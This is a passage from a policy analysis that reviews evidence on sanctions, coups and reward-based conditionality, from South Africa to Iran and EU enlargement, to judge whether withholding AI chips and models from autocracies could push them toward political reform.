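Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État*, studied coups using data on 156 countries from 1972 to 2013, including 183 coup attempts, 86 of them successful. The estimates of how sanctions affect coups vary a good deal with the period and the other causes the analysis accounts for.

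| Countries and years | Change in yearly chance of a coup attempt | Change in yearly chance of a successful coup |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1972–2013, without most political controls | +2.0 points | +2.0 points |
| All, 1972–2013, with political controls | No clear effect | +1.1 points (weak evidence) |
| All, 1972–1991 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| All, 1992–2013 | +1.7 points | +2.1 points |
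| Non-democracies, 1992–2013 | +3.6 points | +4.1 points |

Coup attempts took place in about 3.5 per cent of country-years in the data, so an extra 3.6 points is a large relative increase, but a dictator is still very likely to survive any given year. Langer estimates that sanctions add 4.2 points to the chance of a coup attempt at first, but that this effect shrinks by about 0.7 points a year, which would bring it to zero after roughly six years.

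Personal dictators seem to be the most vulnerable to sanctions. In a 2010 paper that Langer builds on, Escribà-Folch and Wright argued that such a ruler relies on foreign revenue to pay a narrow circle of supporters. Without that money, he has little else to keep them loyal. Ruling parties and military governments cope better with lost income because they have institutions for sharing out jobs, settling quarrels and organising repression.

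Langer's results fit this argument loosely. When Langer excluded personal dictatorships, sanctions no longer had a clear effect on coup attempts after 1991. But the effect also lost statistical significance when Langer excluded single-party regimes, perhaps because fewer cases remained. Langer did not test monarchies separately, so the results offer little guidance on the Gulf states. China has one of the world's most organised ruling parties, so according to the theory it is the type of regime that should withstand pressure best.

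Regime type also affects whether sanctions reduce corruption. Gutmann, Langer and Neuenkirch (2025), in *International Sanctions and Corruption*, studied sanctions against 125 countries between 1971 and 2019. Western sanctions reduced corruption in democracies after three or four years, and reduced it more when the sender was pressing for democracy or human rights. They had no systematic effect in autocracies. The improvement in democracies disappeared once the sanctions ended, which suggests that pressure can improve a government's conduct without changing it permanently.

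A ruler's fall can lead to democracy or to another autocracy. In Guatemala in 1993, after the United States and its allies imposed sanctions, the army removed a president who had dissolved parliament and the courts. An interim president took over, and democratic institutions returned. But officers who seize power can also keep it. Escribà-Folch and Wright later concluded that economic sanctions "increase the risk of regime change leading to a new autocracy".

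This problem would be awkward for a government that uses AI access as leverage. Langer treats a coup as a gamble. Plotters act when pB + (1 − p)C exceeds the value of what they have now, where p is the chance of success, B is the reward for winning and C is the negative payoff from failing. If p is 0.5, B is 100 and C is −60, the gamble is worth 20. An officer who receives favours worth 30 would stay loyal, but would join a plot if those favours shrank to 15.

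Losing AI access might shrink those favours. Promising to restore it for whoever replaces the ruler would also raise B, making a coup more likely. But that would reward the new general for taking power even if he never gave it up. If the sender insists on elections and withholds access from the general too, B falls and the officers have less reason to move. So the policy most likely to remove a dictator is poorly suited to producing a democracy. It could also start a war, since a ruler who knows that his rivals will be richer without him has reason to attack them first.

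### Would losing AI work in the same way?

Sanctions seldom work the way their advocates hope, because rulers protect their supporters with public money and find other suppliers. *International Sanctions against Violent Actors* (Peksen, 2022) describes the hoped-for sequence, in which lost income leaves the ruler less able to pay his soldiers and reward his friends, some of them defect, and he makes concessions to survive.

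The causal chain begins with a loss of government revenue, and a ban on AI would reduce this year's revenue only slightly. A Gulf monarchy would lose investment and customers for its data centres, but it could still pay its police from oil revenue.

The growth lost by going without AI could still add up to a great deal over decades. Park (2024), in *Propping Up Democracy*, finds that the economic advantage influential studies credit to democracy disappears, or even reverses, once the analysis accounts for sanctions on non-democracies. If that is right, sanctions have badly hurt autocracies' economies. But many of these regimes stayed in power, and Peksen names Cuba, Iran and North Korea among those that had outlasted crippling sanctions by 2022. A loss of AI would have to do much more damage, or do it faster, to have a different result.

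Elite defection is easier to imagine, because generals who watch a neighbour's army pull ahead, or businessmen whose half-built data centre stands empty, know how the ruler's refusal to give in hurts them. But the ruler can also use scarce goods to reward loyalty. North Korea's leadership has kept senior officials and officers loyal with luxury goods, better salaries and subsidies. A ruler could use scarce chips similarly if they came through the state, whether from smugglers or from a domestic factory, and the firms that received them would have a reason to stay close to him. Peksen warns that sanctions can strengthen a regime by making its supporters more dependent on it.

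Ordinary sanctions lead people to protest partly by causing hardship. Iranians have protested over prices and a collapsing currency, and have blamed both the sanctions and their own government. People are unlikely to protest over missing the economic growth that better AI would have brought. They might protest if a foreign company switched off a service they used every day for work or study, but the company would then be an obvious target for their anger.

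Sanctions can also encourage protest by signaling outside support. When the sender's complaint is about human rights or democracy, opposition groups tend to read the sanctions as a sign that powerful governments support them. This signal depends more on the demand than on what the sender withholds, so a political condition on AI access could send it even if the ban did little economic harm. That combination may be the most dangerous for protesters, because they would be challenging a ruler whose income and police were intact. Peksen reports robust evidence that sanctioned governments, especially the less democratic ones, respond to such challenges with more violence against their citizens.

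The ruler can also turn the ban to his advantage by presenting it as an attack on the nation and his critics as accomplices in it. A technology ban suits this story well because the government can say that foreign governments want to keep the country backward, and can celebrate a new domestic chip.

The main difference between AI and trade or finance is that governments can use AI directly for repression. Peksen describes a study of African civil wars between 1989 and 2005 in which arms embargoes reduced battle deaths, while economic sanctions increased the violence because they hurt the economy without weakening the fighters. Police states differ from civil wars, but the comparison suggests that withholding the means of violence works better than withholding income. Denying a government advanced surveillance tools would be closer to an arms embargo, though it would achieve little while Chinese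 companies continue to export them.

### The human cost

Sanctions now cover so much of the world that their side effects matter on a large scale. *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions* (Rodriguez 2023) reports that the share of world output produced in countries under UN or Western sanctions has risen from less than 4 per cent to 29 per cent, and that more than a quarter of all countries are affected. According to a University of Denver article on Rodriguez's research, income, poverty, inequality, trade, child mortality, undernourishment, life expectancy and human rights tend to get worse in those countries. Rodriguez attributes much of the harm to sanctions on institutions that the whole economy depends on, such as a central bank or a national oil company.

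The damage from sanctions can continue after they end. Gutmann and colleagues cite earlier work that found no economic recovery in the three years after sanctions ended. They also cite Allen and Webb, who found in 2025 that governments that had cut health spending under sanctions later restored only a small part of it.

A ban on chips or models would not do this kind of harm at first. The country could still sell its oil and import food, and its hospitals would be no worse than the year before. Withholding medicines that AI had helped to design is a harder case. If a sender refused to supply a new cancer drug, patients in the target country would at first die at the same rate as before, but the harm would grow as the drug became standard treatment elsewhere and other cures followed. A researcher who compared the country with its own past might find no rise in deaths, even as the gap with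 its neighbours widened every year. Ordinary sanctions, by contrast, do the most economic damage in the first year.

This difference in timing matters more for statistical analysis than for a patient whose disease is curable across the border. The two kinds of sanction would have much in common politically. The ruler and his generals could fly abroad for treatment or have the drug smuggled in, just as they shield themselves from shortages now, so most of the deaths would be among people with no say in the decision. A travel ban on the elite and their families would spread the burden more fairly, but the wider shift to targeted sanctions has not yet produced better results for democracy.

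Amodei's later plans avoid the worst of this harm by offering AI-enabled drugs to every country, but they would leave the status of some other medical uses unclear. A hospital may need restricted chips to run a diagnostic model, and a university may need them to develop treatments for a disease that foreign companies ignore. People who already rely on a hosted model for medical advice would lose it overnight if the developer closed their accounts. Of all the effects of cutting off AI, that loss would be the most similar to the harm ordinary sanctions do.

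## Cases where outside pressure aimed at political change

Case histories can show how pressure on a bank or a port reached the people who make decisions, which success rates can't show. But the best-known cases are famous because a government changed, and several other things had usually changed at about the same time. South Africa faced both an arms embargo and a township revolt, and no one can test which mattered by rerunning its history without one of them.

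### South Africa

South Africa is the strongest case for sanctions, because its white minority government gave up power through an election after many years of foreign pressure to do so. The National Party had enforced apartheid since 1948, with laws that sorted people by race and denied the black majority the vote, free movement and most of the land.

The US Congress set out the clearest list of demands in the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986. The act asked the South African government to free Nelson Mandela and other political prisoners, end the state of emergency, legalise opposition parties, repeal two of the main racial laws and start negotiating with black leaders. The US president could ease the sanctions once the government had freed the prisoners and met three of the other four conditions. The government could therefore earn relief before holding an election, although it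 was clear that negotiations would probably lead to one.

The UN Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo on South Africa in 1963 and made it compulsory in 1977. South Africa responded by building an arms industry, and by the 1980s it was exporting artillery. But it could not build modern fighter aircraft, and in 1987 and 1988 its ageing jets lost control of the air over southern Angola to Cuban pilots in newer Soviet ones. Soon afterwards South Africa agreed to withdraw from Angola and accept independence for Namibia. The embargo seems to have hurt most where the technology was most advanced, which gives some support to the case for withholding AI chips. But this happened during a foreign war against a better-equipped enemy, and the embargo did not disarm the police at home.

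Arab producers stopped selling oil to South Africa in 1973, and Iran stopped after its 1979 revolution. South Africa replaced almost all of this oil by buying from middlemen and making fuel from coal, but at a heavy cost. In 1986 President P. W. Botha put the extra cost between 1973 and 1984 at 22 billion rand.

The computer embargo on South Africa is the closest precedent for withholding AI. The government used foreign computers to run its population register and the pass system, which controlled where black people could live and work. The United States banned sales to the army and police in 1978, and in 1985 extended the ban to other agencies that enforced apartheid. Private companies could still buy computers, and when IBM left in 1987 it sold its business to a local firm that went on supplying IBM products. The government abolished the pass laws in 1986, but there is little sign that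 a shortage of computers forced the decision. Millions of people had been defying the laws, and employers wanted black workers in the cities.

Bankers had more effect on South Africa. The Overseas Development Institute, a British research body, reported that loans had grown from 40 per cent of the country's foreign liabilities in 1970 to over 70 per cent in 1984. Its foreign debt was $23 billion, and by 1985 nearly three-quarters of that was due within a year. In July 1985 Botha declared a state of emergency to put down the revolt in the black townships. At the end of the month Chase Manhattan, an American bank, stopped renewing its loans, and other banks followed. Foreigners expected Botha to announce major reforms in a speech in August, but he announced almost none. The rand collapsed, and the government closed the currency and stock markets and suspended repayment of about $14 billion.

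No foreign government had planned this. Chase wanted to leave because the revolt had made South Africa risky and its business there was attracting protests at home. Official sanctions then made it harder for the money to return. Washington banned new bank loans to the South African government in 1985, and Multinational Monitor (1986), an American magazine, reported that four US banks had ruled out new loans until apartheid ended, though Citibank and Chase had made no such promise. According to Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, Congress overrode President Reagan's milder measures with the 1986 Act, which also banned new investment but left out gold, diamonds and strategic minerals. South Africa could still export, but it had to use much of the proceeds to repay old debts.

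The pressure reached the government through people it depended on. In September 1985 a group of white business leaders flew to Zambia to meet the exiled African National Congress (ANC), the main black opposition movement. In November the justice minister visited Mandela in hospital, and secret talks followed. F. W. de Klerk replaced Botha in 1989, and in February 1990 he legalised the ANC and freed Mandela. In a 1992 referendum, 69 per cent of white voters supported negotiations. The ANC won the first election open to all races in 1994.

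### What ended apartheid?

The two leaders who negotiated the end of apartheid gave different explanations for why it ended. In 1993 *Time* asked Mandela whether sanctions had hastened its end, and he answered "Oh, there is no doubt", according to WHYY's *Mandela’s South Africa makes case for potency of economic sanctions*. In his 1990 speech to parliament, as summarised by the website The African File, de Klerk pointed to the violence inside the country and the end of communism in Europe, which made it safer to legalise the ANC. Each man had a reason to prefer his own account. Mandela had supported sanctions from prison, and de Klerk would not have wanted to tell white voters that foreigners had forced him to act.

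Some economists think sanctions on South Africa did nothing useful or even helped its government. Reason's *Did Economic Sanctions Help End Apartheid in South Africa?* quotes Thomas Hazlett, who points out that growth sped up after Europe and the United States imposed sanctions in autumn 1986. South African businesses also made $5 billion to $10 billion by buying the assets of departing Western firms at fire-sale prices. Citing work by Anton Lowenberg and William Kaempfer, the American free-market institute AIER adds that the companies that left tended to be the most socially responsible, so their departure hurt South African workers. The same could happen if American cloud companies had to leave an autocracy and the ruler's friends bought their data centres.

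The windfalls were real, but the growth figures are weaker evidence than Hazlett suggests. The economy was recovering from a recession, growth peaked at about 4 per cent in 1988, and by 1990 output was shrinking. Still, sanctions never came close to ruining the country. In *South Africa*, an intelligence assessment of the country's economic weak points, the CIA foresaw no single outside pressure that would cause a rapid collapse, short of a steep and lasting fall in the gold price. It also expected Pretoria to shift the burden onto black people by cutting social spending, taxing food and employing fewer of them.

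If sanctions worked, they did so by convincing white South Africans that they could not keep both apartheid and their place in the world economy. This effect is hard to measure. The end of the Cold War explains the timing of de Klerk's speech well, but the talks with Mandela began four years before the Berlin Wall fell. In the most plausible account, the revolt made it harder for the government to refuse change, the loss of credit added to that pressure, and the Soviet collapse made it less dangerous to concede, because the ANC had lost its most powerful backer. The final settlement reduced the danger further by guaranteeing civil servants' jobs and providing for five years of shared government, in which de Klerk became a deputy president.

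South Africa also differed from most autocracies in a way that helped the countries imposing sanctions. Its white citizens had competitive elections, a fairly free press and private companies strong enough to defy the president, none of which China has.

### Rhodesia and its patron

The white government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain in November 1965 to avoid majority rule. Britain imposed sanctions at once, and by 1968 the United Nations had banned almost all trade with Rhodesia. The economy still grew quickly until the mid-1970s. South Africa and Portuguese-ruled Mozambique carried Rhodesian goods to world markets, and a British inquiry later found that subsidiaries of BP and Shell had helped supply the country with oil.

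Rhodesia's position worsened when it lost its neighbours' support. Mozambique became independent in 1975, closed the border the next year and sheltered guerrillas. South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, wanted better relations with black African states and did not want a long war next door. In 1976 he held back fuel and munitions and withdrew helicopter crews. That September Ian Smith, Rhodesia's prime minister, publicly accepted majority rule within two years, which eleven years of British and UN sanctions had not made him do. The war continued for three more years before the two sides reached a settlement, which reserved 20 of 100 parliamentary seats for whites.

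Pape and Elliott disagreed over how much the guerrillas and the economy each contributed to political change in Rhodesia. The role of South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, suggests that a small government under siege may be most vulnerable to pressure from its last ally. An autocracy cut off from American AI would probably turn to China, which would then have the leverage.

*MNC Decision Making under Sanctions*, a comparison of how multinational companies behaved, asks why Rhodesia held out for 15 years while South Africa "barely survived seven". The contrast is misleading because the United Nations never imposed a general trade ban on South Africa, and the arms embargo lasted more than 30 years. Counting from 1985 leaves out most of the pressure on South Africa and most of its resistance.

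### Soviet emigration

In 1972 Senator Henry Jackson proposed denying normal tariff rates and government credits to communist countries that stopped their citizens from leaving. Congress passed the rule, known as the Jackson–Vanik amendment, as part of the Trade Act of 1974, and President Ford signed it in January 1975. It was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union's restrictions on Jewish emigration. The demand was limited, since a government can allow emigration without sharing power with its remaining citizens.

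| Year | Jewish emigrants, rounded | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | |
| 1971 | 13,000 | |
| 1972 | 32,000 | Nixon visits Moscow; Moscow imposes an exit tax on educated emigrants; Jackson announces his amendment |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Moscow stops collecting the tax |
| 1974 | 21,000 | Congress caps loans to Moscow and passes the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
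| 1976 | 14,000 | |
| 1977 | 17,000 | |
| 1978 | 29,000 | |
| 1979 | 51,000 | The two countries sign an arms treaty in June; Soviet troops enter Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | 21,000 | The United States restricts grain sales |
| 1981 | 9,000 | |
| 1982 | 3,000 | |
| 1983–1986 | About 1,000 a year | |
| 1987 | 8,000 | Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms widen |
| 1988 | 19,000 | |
| 1989 | 71,000 | |
| 1990 | Over 180,000 | The United States waives the restrictions in December |

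Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union was high while the Jackson-Vanik amendment was only a threat, and it fell by almost two-thirds between 1973 and 1975 as the amendment became law. Moscow's decision to drop the exit tax is the best evidence that the threat worked. The bargain then collapsed, as bargaining theory would predict. Jackson announced in October 1974 that he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year, which made a quiet concession look like a public surrender. Congress also limited new loans to $300 million over four years, so Moscow stood to gain less from a concession that had become more politically damaging.

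After that, the numbers followed relations between the superpowers more closely than they followed the law, which hardly changed. They rose when Moscow wanted an arms treaty and better trade, and collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan. The amendment's offer still stood, and Gorbachev may eventually have taken it up because he needed Western trade. But he probably had reasons of his own, since he was also freeing dissidents and loosening censorship, which the amendment did not ask for.

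Romania shows the limit of pressure through trade benefits that come up for renewal each year. From 1975 the United States gave it normal tariffs, subject to a yearly review, and Romania let some people emigrate. In 1988 its ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, gave up the normal tariff treatment to escape further criticism of his human rights record.

### China's trade status, 1993–94

China also needed a yearly waiver under Jackson–Vanik to keep normal US tariff rates. In May 1993 President Clinton renewed the waiver for a year but set conditions for the next renewal. China had to allow emigration and stop exporting goods made by prisoners. It also had to make "overall significant progress" on other matters, including freeing and accounting for political prisoners, protecting Tibetan culture and allowing foreign broadcasts.

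China had much to lose. By American figures, it sold the United States more than $30 billion of goods in 1993, about a third of its exports, and losing normal tariff rates would have multiplied the duties on many of them. None of the conditions required an election. In theory, this was a better opportunity for coercion than the chip controls offer now.

Beijing expected Washington to give way. American companies lobbied hard for renewal, and the Treasury and Commerce departments were unenthusiastic about the threat. Chinese police detained prominent dissidents around the time Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited in March 1994 to press for progress. On 26 May Clinton admitted that China had not made the overall progress he had asked for, but he renewed its trade status anyway and ended the link with human rights. He also banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

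China made a few concessions. In April 1994 it let Wang Juntao, jailed after the Tiananmen Square protests, leave for the United States. But the same month police detained Wei Jingsheng, the country's best-known dissident. They had released him the previous September, while Beijing was bidding to host the Olympic Games.

Washington never imposed the penalty, so the episode can't show how China would have responded to it. It does show the effect of a threat that would cost the sender's own companies billions. The chip ban has partly overcome that weakness, since the United States has already accepted the lost sales. But China depended on American buyers in 1994 far more than it depends on American chips today.

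### Libya's bargain

Muammar Gaddafi of Libya made the largest concession of any ruler in these cases who stayed in office. The United Nations banned flights and arms sales to Libya in 1992, after he refused to hand over two men suspected of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In 1993 it also banned sales of some oil equipment. Gaddafi surrendered the suspects in 1999, later agreed to compensate the victims' families, and gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003. The United States lifted most of its own sanctions the next year.

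There are three competing explanations for Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. Sanctions had kept Libya from modernising its oil industry. Libyan officials opened the final talks in March 2003, just before American and British forces invaded Iraq. That October, Western governments seized a ship carrying nuclear equipment to Libya, which made the nuclear programme harder to hide. Fear of invasion can't fully explain the decision, since Libyan envoys had already offered to discuss chemical weapons in 1999, but it may well have determined the timing.

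Every explanation relies on the fact that the deal did not require Gaddafi to share power and that he had American assurances about his own survival. His prisons and security services stayed as they were.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. In March NATO countries began air strikes under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and in October rebels killed him. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the West had tricked Libya into disarming, and Iran's supreme leader drew a similar lesson. Both accounts leave out the revolt and Gaddafi's attacks on his own people, which the 2003 disarmament deal had never covered. But that distinction does little to reassure a nervous ruler, because a government that wants political change can promise not to invade but can hardly promise to stand by while he shoots the people demanding it.

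### Two long failures

The United States has kept an embargo on Cuba since the early 1960s. Peksen notes that Soviet aid helped Cuba withstand it. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Cuban output fell by about a third in a few years, but the Communist Party stayed in power. In 1996 Congress wrote into law that the embargo could end only after a transition to a government that included neither Fidel nor Raúl Castro, so neither man had anything to gain from partial compliance. The more modest exchange of 2014 and 2015, in which the two countries restored relations, did get 53 political prisoners released.

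*Understanding and improving sanctions today* (Sabatini and Isard, 2025) recommends a limited goal, stated publicly from the start, with planned steps for easing the pressure. The sanctions on Iraq had neither for long. The United Nations imposed them in August 1990 to get Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, but that took a war. It then kept them in place to make Iraq disarm, while American leaders said they should remain as long as Saddam Hussein ruled. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found that he had given up most of his banned weapons in the 1990s. Sanctions, inspections and bombing had together achieved the limited aim of disarmament without weakening his hold on power. By then, most Iraqis depended on government food rations, which gave the regime another means of control.

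### Venezuela, Cuba and Iran in 2026

In 2026 the United States combined economic pressure with military force on a scale that makes older lists of failures incomplete.

The United States imposed financial sanctions on Venezuela in 2017 and cut off most oil trade with it in 2019. In 2020 it proposed a plan to ease sanctions in steps if Venezuela freed all political prisoners, appointed a new electoral council and supreme court, and sent foreign security forces home. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, writes that the plan "stayed on paper" while President Nicolás Maduro entrenched himself. Later sanctions relief secured a presidential election in 2024, but his government falsified the results.

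American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York to face criminal charges. More than eight years of sanctions had weakened Venezuela's economy without removing him. But the raid left most of his government in place. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Xinhua's *U.S. lifts sanctions on Venezuela's National Assembly president* (2026) reports that Washington lifted its sanctions on her in April and on her brother Jorge, who leads the legislature, in October. It gave no reason for the second decision.

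Elections have not followed. *Venezuela for the Venezuelans* describes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's plan to move from stabilisation to recovery and only then to a political transition, with no election date set until the first two stages are done. In a policy paper for the London institute Chatham House, Sabatini (2026) warned in April that a long delay could consolidate the repressive apparatus that Maduro left behind. In September Rey Maté (2026), in *Sin elecciones a la vista*, still found no vote in sight. That month Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuela’s Democratic Transition Has 7% Progress* (2026) presented a tracker with 60 indicators that put the transition at 7% complete. The figure depends on how the tracker's designers weigh the indicators, but the transition is clearly incomplete. Washington now has more influence in Caracas than any sanctions gave it, but it has put other goals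 ahead of elections.

Cuba has faced unusually severe pressure without being invaded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s ‘Maximum Pressure’ Campaign on Cuba, Explained* reports that from January the United States severely limited oil shipments to the island, which had three nationwide blackouts in March alone. American officials wanted political and economic liberalisation, possibly including the removal of President Miguel Díaz-Canel. *Secret U.S.-Cuba Energy Deal Could Have Solved Crisis, But Was Thwarted* (Castillo, 2026), which retells a Miami Herald investigation, reports that Washington considered supplying oil if Havana privatised its state oil company and Díaz-Canel left office, but the plan fell through.

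In June Cuba approved a set of free-market reforms. *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill* (Rodríguez, 2026) quotes the foreign minister calling them a matter of "total and absolute sovereignty" that the two governments had never discussed. His denial is weak evidence, since leaders seldom admit to giving in, and a country without fuel has obvious reasons to loosen its economy. Washington responded with more sanctions, which gave Havana no reason to expect a reward for going further. On 5 November the US Treasury sanctioned Cuban oil shippers and exposed four more economic sectors to penalties, according to The Rio Times' *US Sanctions Cuban Oil Shippers, Two Ships* (2026). The same day the Cuban state outlet Cubadebate reported in *Bruno Rodríguez* (2026) that talks continued without much result and that Havana would not accept political change as a condition. Pressure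 may have produced some economic reform, but it had produced no political opening by late 2026.

Outside pressure on Iran has concerned nuclear weapons more than domestic politics. The 2015 agreement gave Iran sanctions relief in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States abandoned it in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. That made any later American promise harder to believe. The Trump administration began imposing new sanctions in February 2025, attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and blockaded its ports in April. In June a new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, approved a deal to end the war and Washington lifted the blockade, according to The Straits Times' *Iran’s supreme leader says he approved deal as US lifts ports blockade* (2026). But Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *With war likely over, Iranian rulers must face demands*, described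 hardliners who felt they had won and were confident they could crush dissent by force.

The deal did not keep the peace for long. In August Washington intensified its sanctions. *Mediators Gave Iran a Proposal to Avoid Returning to War* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in October mediators proposed that Iran admit UN nuclear inspectors in return for relief. That demand was limited, but Salem (2026), in *Iran’s hardliners see a weakened Trump*, found that Iranian hardliners were demanding more after Trump's party lost the midterm elections. On 24 November Iran's chief negotiator refused to talk until Washington met seven conditions, which reportedly include lifting the sanctions and ending the renewed blockade (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Insists No Talks with the US Until Its Conditions Are Met*, 2026).

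Shalal (2026), in *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*, reports the American view that the campaign has halted Iran's oil trade and driven its currency to a record low. Judged by the harm done, the Treasury is right. But Iran had not made the concession by early December, and analysts cited by Gornall (2026), in *Will ever-tightening economic squeeze force Iran to make concessions?*, thought hardship was more likely to bring further disruption in the region than compromise. Bombing, blockade and sanctions have overlapped, so no one can say what sanctions alone would have done. Even together they have not produced political reform, which is discouraging for a plan that would withhold only computing.

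### Which conditions AI denial would meet

The cases differ most in whether the ruling group could live with the demand and whether it had reason to believe in relief.

| Case | Organised opposition | Dependence on those applying pressure | Could the rulers live with compliance? | Believable relief? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Strong | High for credit | Yes, with guarantees | Yes | Majority rule |
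| Rhodesia | Strong and armed | Low on Britain, high on South Africa | Partly | Yes, by 1979 | Majority rule after a war |
| Soviet emigration | Small | Low | Yes | Weak after 1974 | Emigration rose and fell with relations |
| China, 1993–94 | Crushed in 1989 | High for exports | Mostly | Yes, but the threat was weak | A few releases |
| Libya, 2003 | Weak | Moderate | Yes | Yes, until 2011 | Disarmament, no political reform |
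| Iraq | Crushed | High | No, once removal was the aim | No | Disarmament; an invasion removed the ruler |
| Cuba | Weak | Low at first, high for fuel in 2026 | No | Weak | Some economic reform |
| Venezuela | Strong | High for oil sales | No | Doubtful | A raid removed the ruler; no election yet |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Large protests, violently suppressed | High for access to oil markets | Probably, on inspections | Weak since 2018 | No lasting agreement |

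Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the judgements in the table are rough. Venezuela had a strong opposition and a heavily dependent economy, but its rulers saw no safe way out, whereas South Africa's rulers did and had an organised opponent that could negotiate and keep its side of a bargain.

Denying AI to an authoritarian government would not create an organised opposition that the government could negotiate with. It might slightly help an existing opposition by keeping better surveillance tools from the police, provided Chinese suppliers did not fill the gap. In China, the Communist Party has left no such opposition to help.

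A target's dependence varies with what the sender withholds. South Africa's lenders had leverage because much of the country's debt fell due within months and they could simply refuse to renew it. Hosted models and rented computing would give a supplier similar leverage. A ban on new chips acts more slowly and gives the target time to adapt, as the arms embargo did for South Africa. The Gulf monarchies could come to depend on American computing much as Pretoria depended on short-term credit, but China is working to avoid such dependence.

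The sender can choose the remaining conditions, at least in principle. It can demand the release of prisoners instead of elections, list its terms as Congress did for South Africa in 1986, and restore access as soon as the target meets them. With a small, friendly autocracy whose data centres are full of American chips, these choices would meet most of the conditions for a modest concession. But South Africa's rulers considered a large concession because they could no longer govern the country in the old way, and that pressure would still be missing.

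## Cases where benefits were offered in return for reform

Amodei hopes that the benefits of joining his coalition will be so large that governments reform in order to join. The European Union (EU) has come closest to making such an offer work. Between 2004 and 2013 it admitted eleven countries that had been under communist rule in 1989. Atoms for Peace, Amodei's own comparison, asked much less of the countries that took part. With the Helsinki Final Act and China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), the governments got most of what they wanted at the start, and others could only hope that they would reform.

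### What the EU asked of applicants

At a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993, the EU's leaders promised membership to the central and eastern European countries associated with it, once those countries met certain conditions (European Council 1993). They had to have stable institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. They also needed a working market economy and the ability to take on the duties of membership. The leaders would also consider the EU's own "capacity to absorb new members", which applicants could not change.

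At first nobody checked whether applicants were meeting these conditions. *The Leverage of International Institutions on Democratizing States* (Vachudova, 2001) calls the EU's influence in this period "passive leverage", meaning the attraction of joining. In Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, former opponents of communism had taken power and were already building democracies. In Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria, nationalist governments said they wanted to join but did not change how they governed. Vachudova finds that until 1994 the EU had almost no effect on which of these paths a country took. So some of the countries best known as successes of EU enlargement would probably have become democracies without any conditions.

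From 1995 the EU applied "active leverage". The European Commission, the EU's executive, compared each applicant's laws with about 80,000 pages of EU rules, divided into 29 subjects. In July 1997 it published an opinion on every applicant, followed by yearly reports. Applicants had to pass the political test before negotiations could begin, but had several more years to meet the economic one. They could negotiate how long they had to adopt a rule, but not its content.

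Few autocracies would let foreign officials examine their courts and ministries this closely. The applicants allowed it because they wanted to join the EU, and some members would have been happy to see them give up.

### Slovakia's 1998 election

Slovakia's prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, said he wanted EU membership while he harassed the opposition and ignored court rulings. The EU sent formal protests in 1995, 1996 and 1997. Vachudova credits them with preventing a few excesses, such as the expulsion of an elected party from parliament, but they did not change how he governed. The EU never suspended its trade agreement with Slovakia, although the agreement allowed this and Slovakia's ruling elite depended on the exports. Suspension would also have cost Western companies money.

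Exclusion from the EU accession negotiations was a more serious penalty. *The avis*, a summary of the European Commission's 1997 opinions, lists Slovakia as the only country to fail the political criteria completely, even though it met the economic ones. Slovakia's government could have met the political criteria without spending much money.

In September 1998 Mečiar's party still won the most votes, but four opposition parties together took 93 of the 150 seats and formed a government. Slovakia began EU accession negotiations in 2000 and joined in 2004.

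Researchers disagree about how much of this the EU caused. In 2001 Vachudova argued that the EU's influence had worked through voters and the opposition, since Mečiar hardly responded to it. Vachudova later accepted that voters in Slovakia and four other countries had more immediate reasons to reject their governments, but held that the EU shaped the opposition's programme before the election and its reforms afterwards. Haughton thinks even this kind of account exaggerates the EU's influence, which he finds strongest when the EU is deciding whether to open negotiations. *Combatting Illiberalism in the Heart of Europe* attributes Mečiar's defeat to civic campaigns and cooperation between opposition parties.

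Slovakia's rapid catch-up after 1998 is the most convincing evidence of EU influence. But every account of that influence depends on Mečiar facing an election he could lose, and on his leaving office when he lost it.

### Belarus, and offers short of membership

Belarus borders three EU countries but has never applied for EU membership or been offered it. Alexander Lukashenko won a free election there in 1994 and then removed most of the limits on his power, while cheap Russian oil and gas supported the economy. In November 2010 the Polish and German foreign ministers flew to Minsk and offered about €3 billion in aid if the coming presidential election was free and fair. The official count gave Lukashenko about 80 per cent of the vote. On election night police beat protesters and arrested more than 600 people, including most of the rival candidates.

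Lukashenko has been willing to make smaller concessions in return for sanctions relief. In September and December 2025, he freed 175 prisoners in two deals with the United States, which eased sanctions on Belarus's national airline and on potash, a major export. More than a thousand political prisoners remained in jail.

His refusal in 2010 fits a wider pattern. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008), in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood*, studied 36 countries near the EU between 1988 and 2004. They found that EU conditions strongly affected democracy when the reward was membership, but had no reliable effect when the reward was smaller, such as a partnership and cooperation agreement. The EU may have offered membership to the countries most likely to reform, though the study accounted for wealth and ties with other countries.

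### Credible promises and costly reforms

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, review research on why governments meet EU conditions. In their model, a government complies if it values the reward more than what it would lose at home by complying, much as a ruler in bargaining theory weighs access to AI against the risk of losing office. Rewards work better when they are large and will arrive soon, and when the conditions are clear. The government must also believe that it will get the reward if, and only if, it complies. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier conclude that this credibility mattered most.

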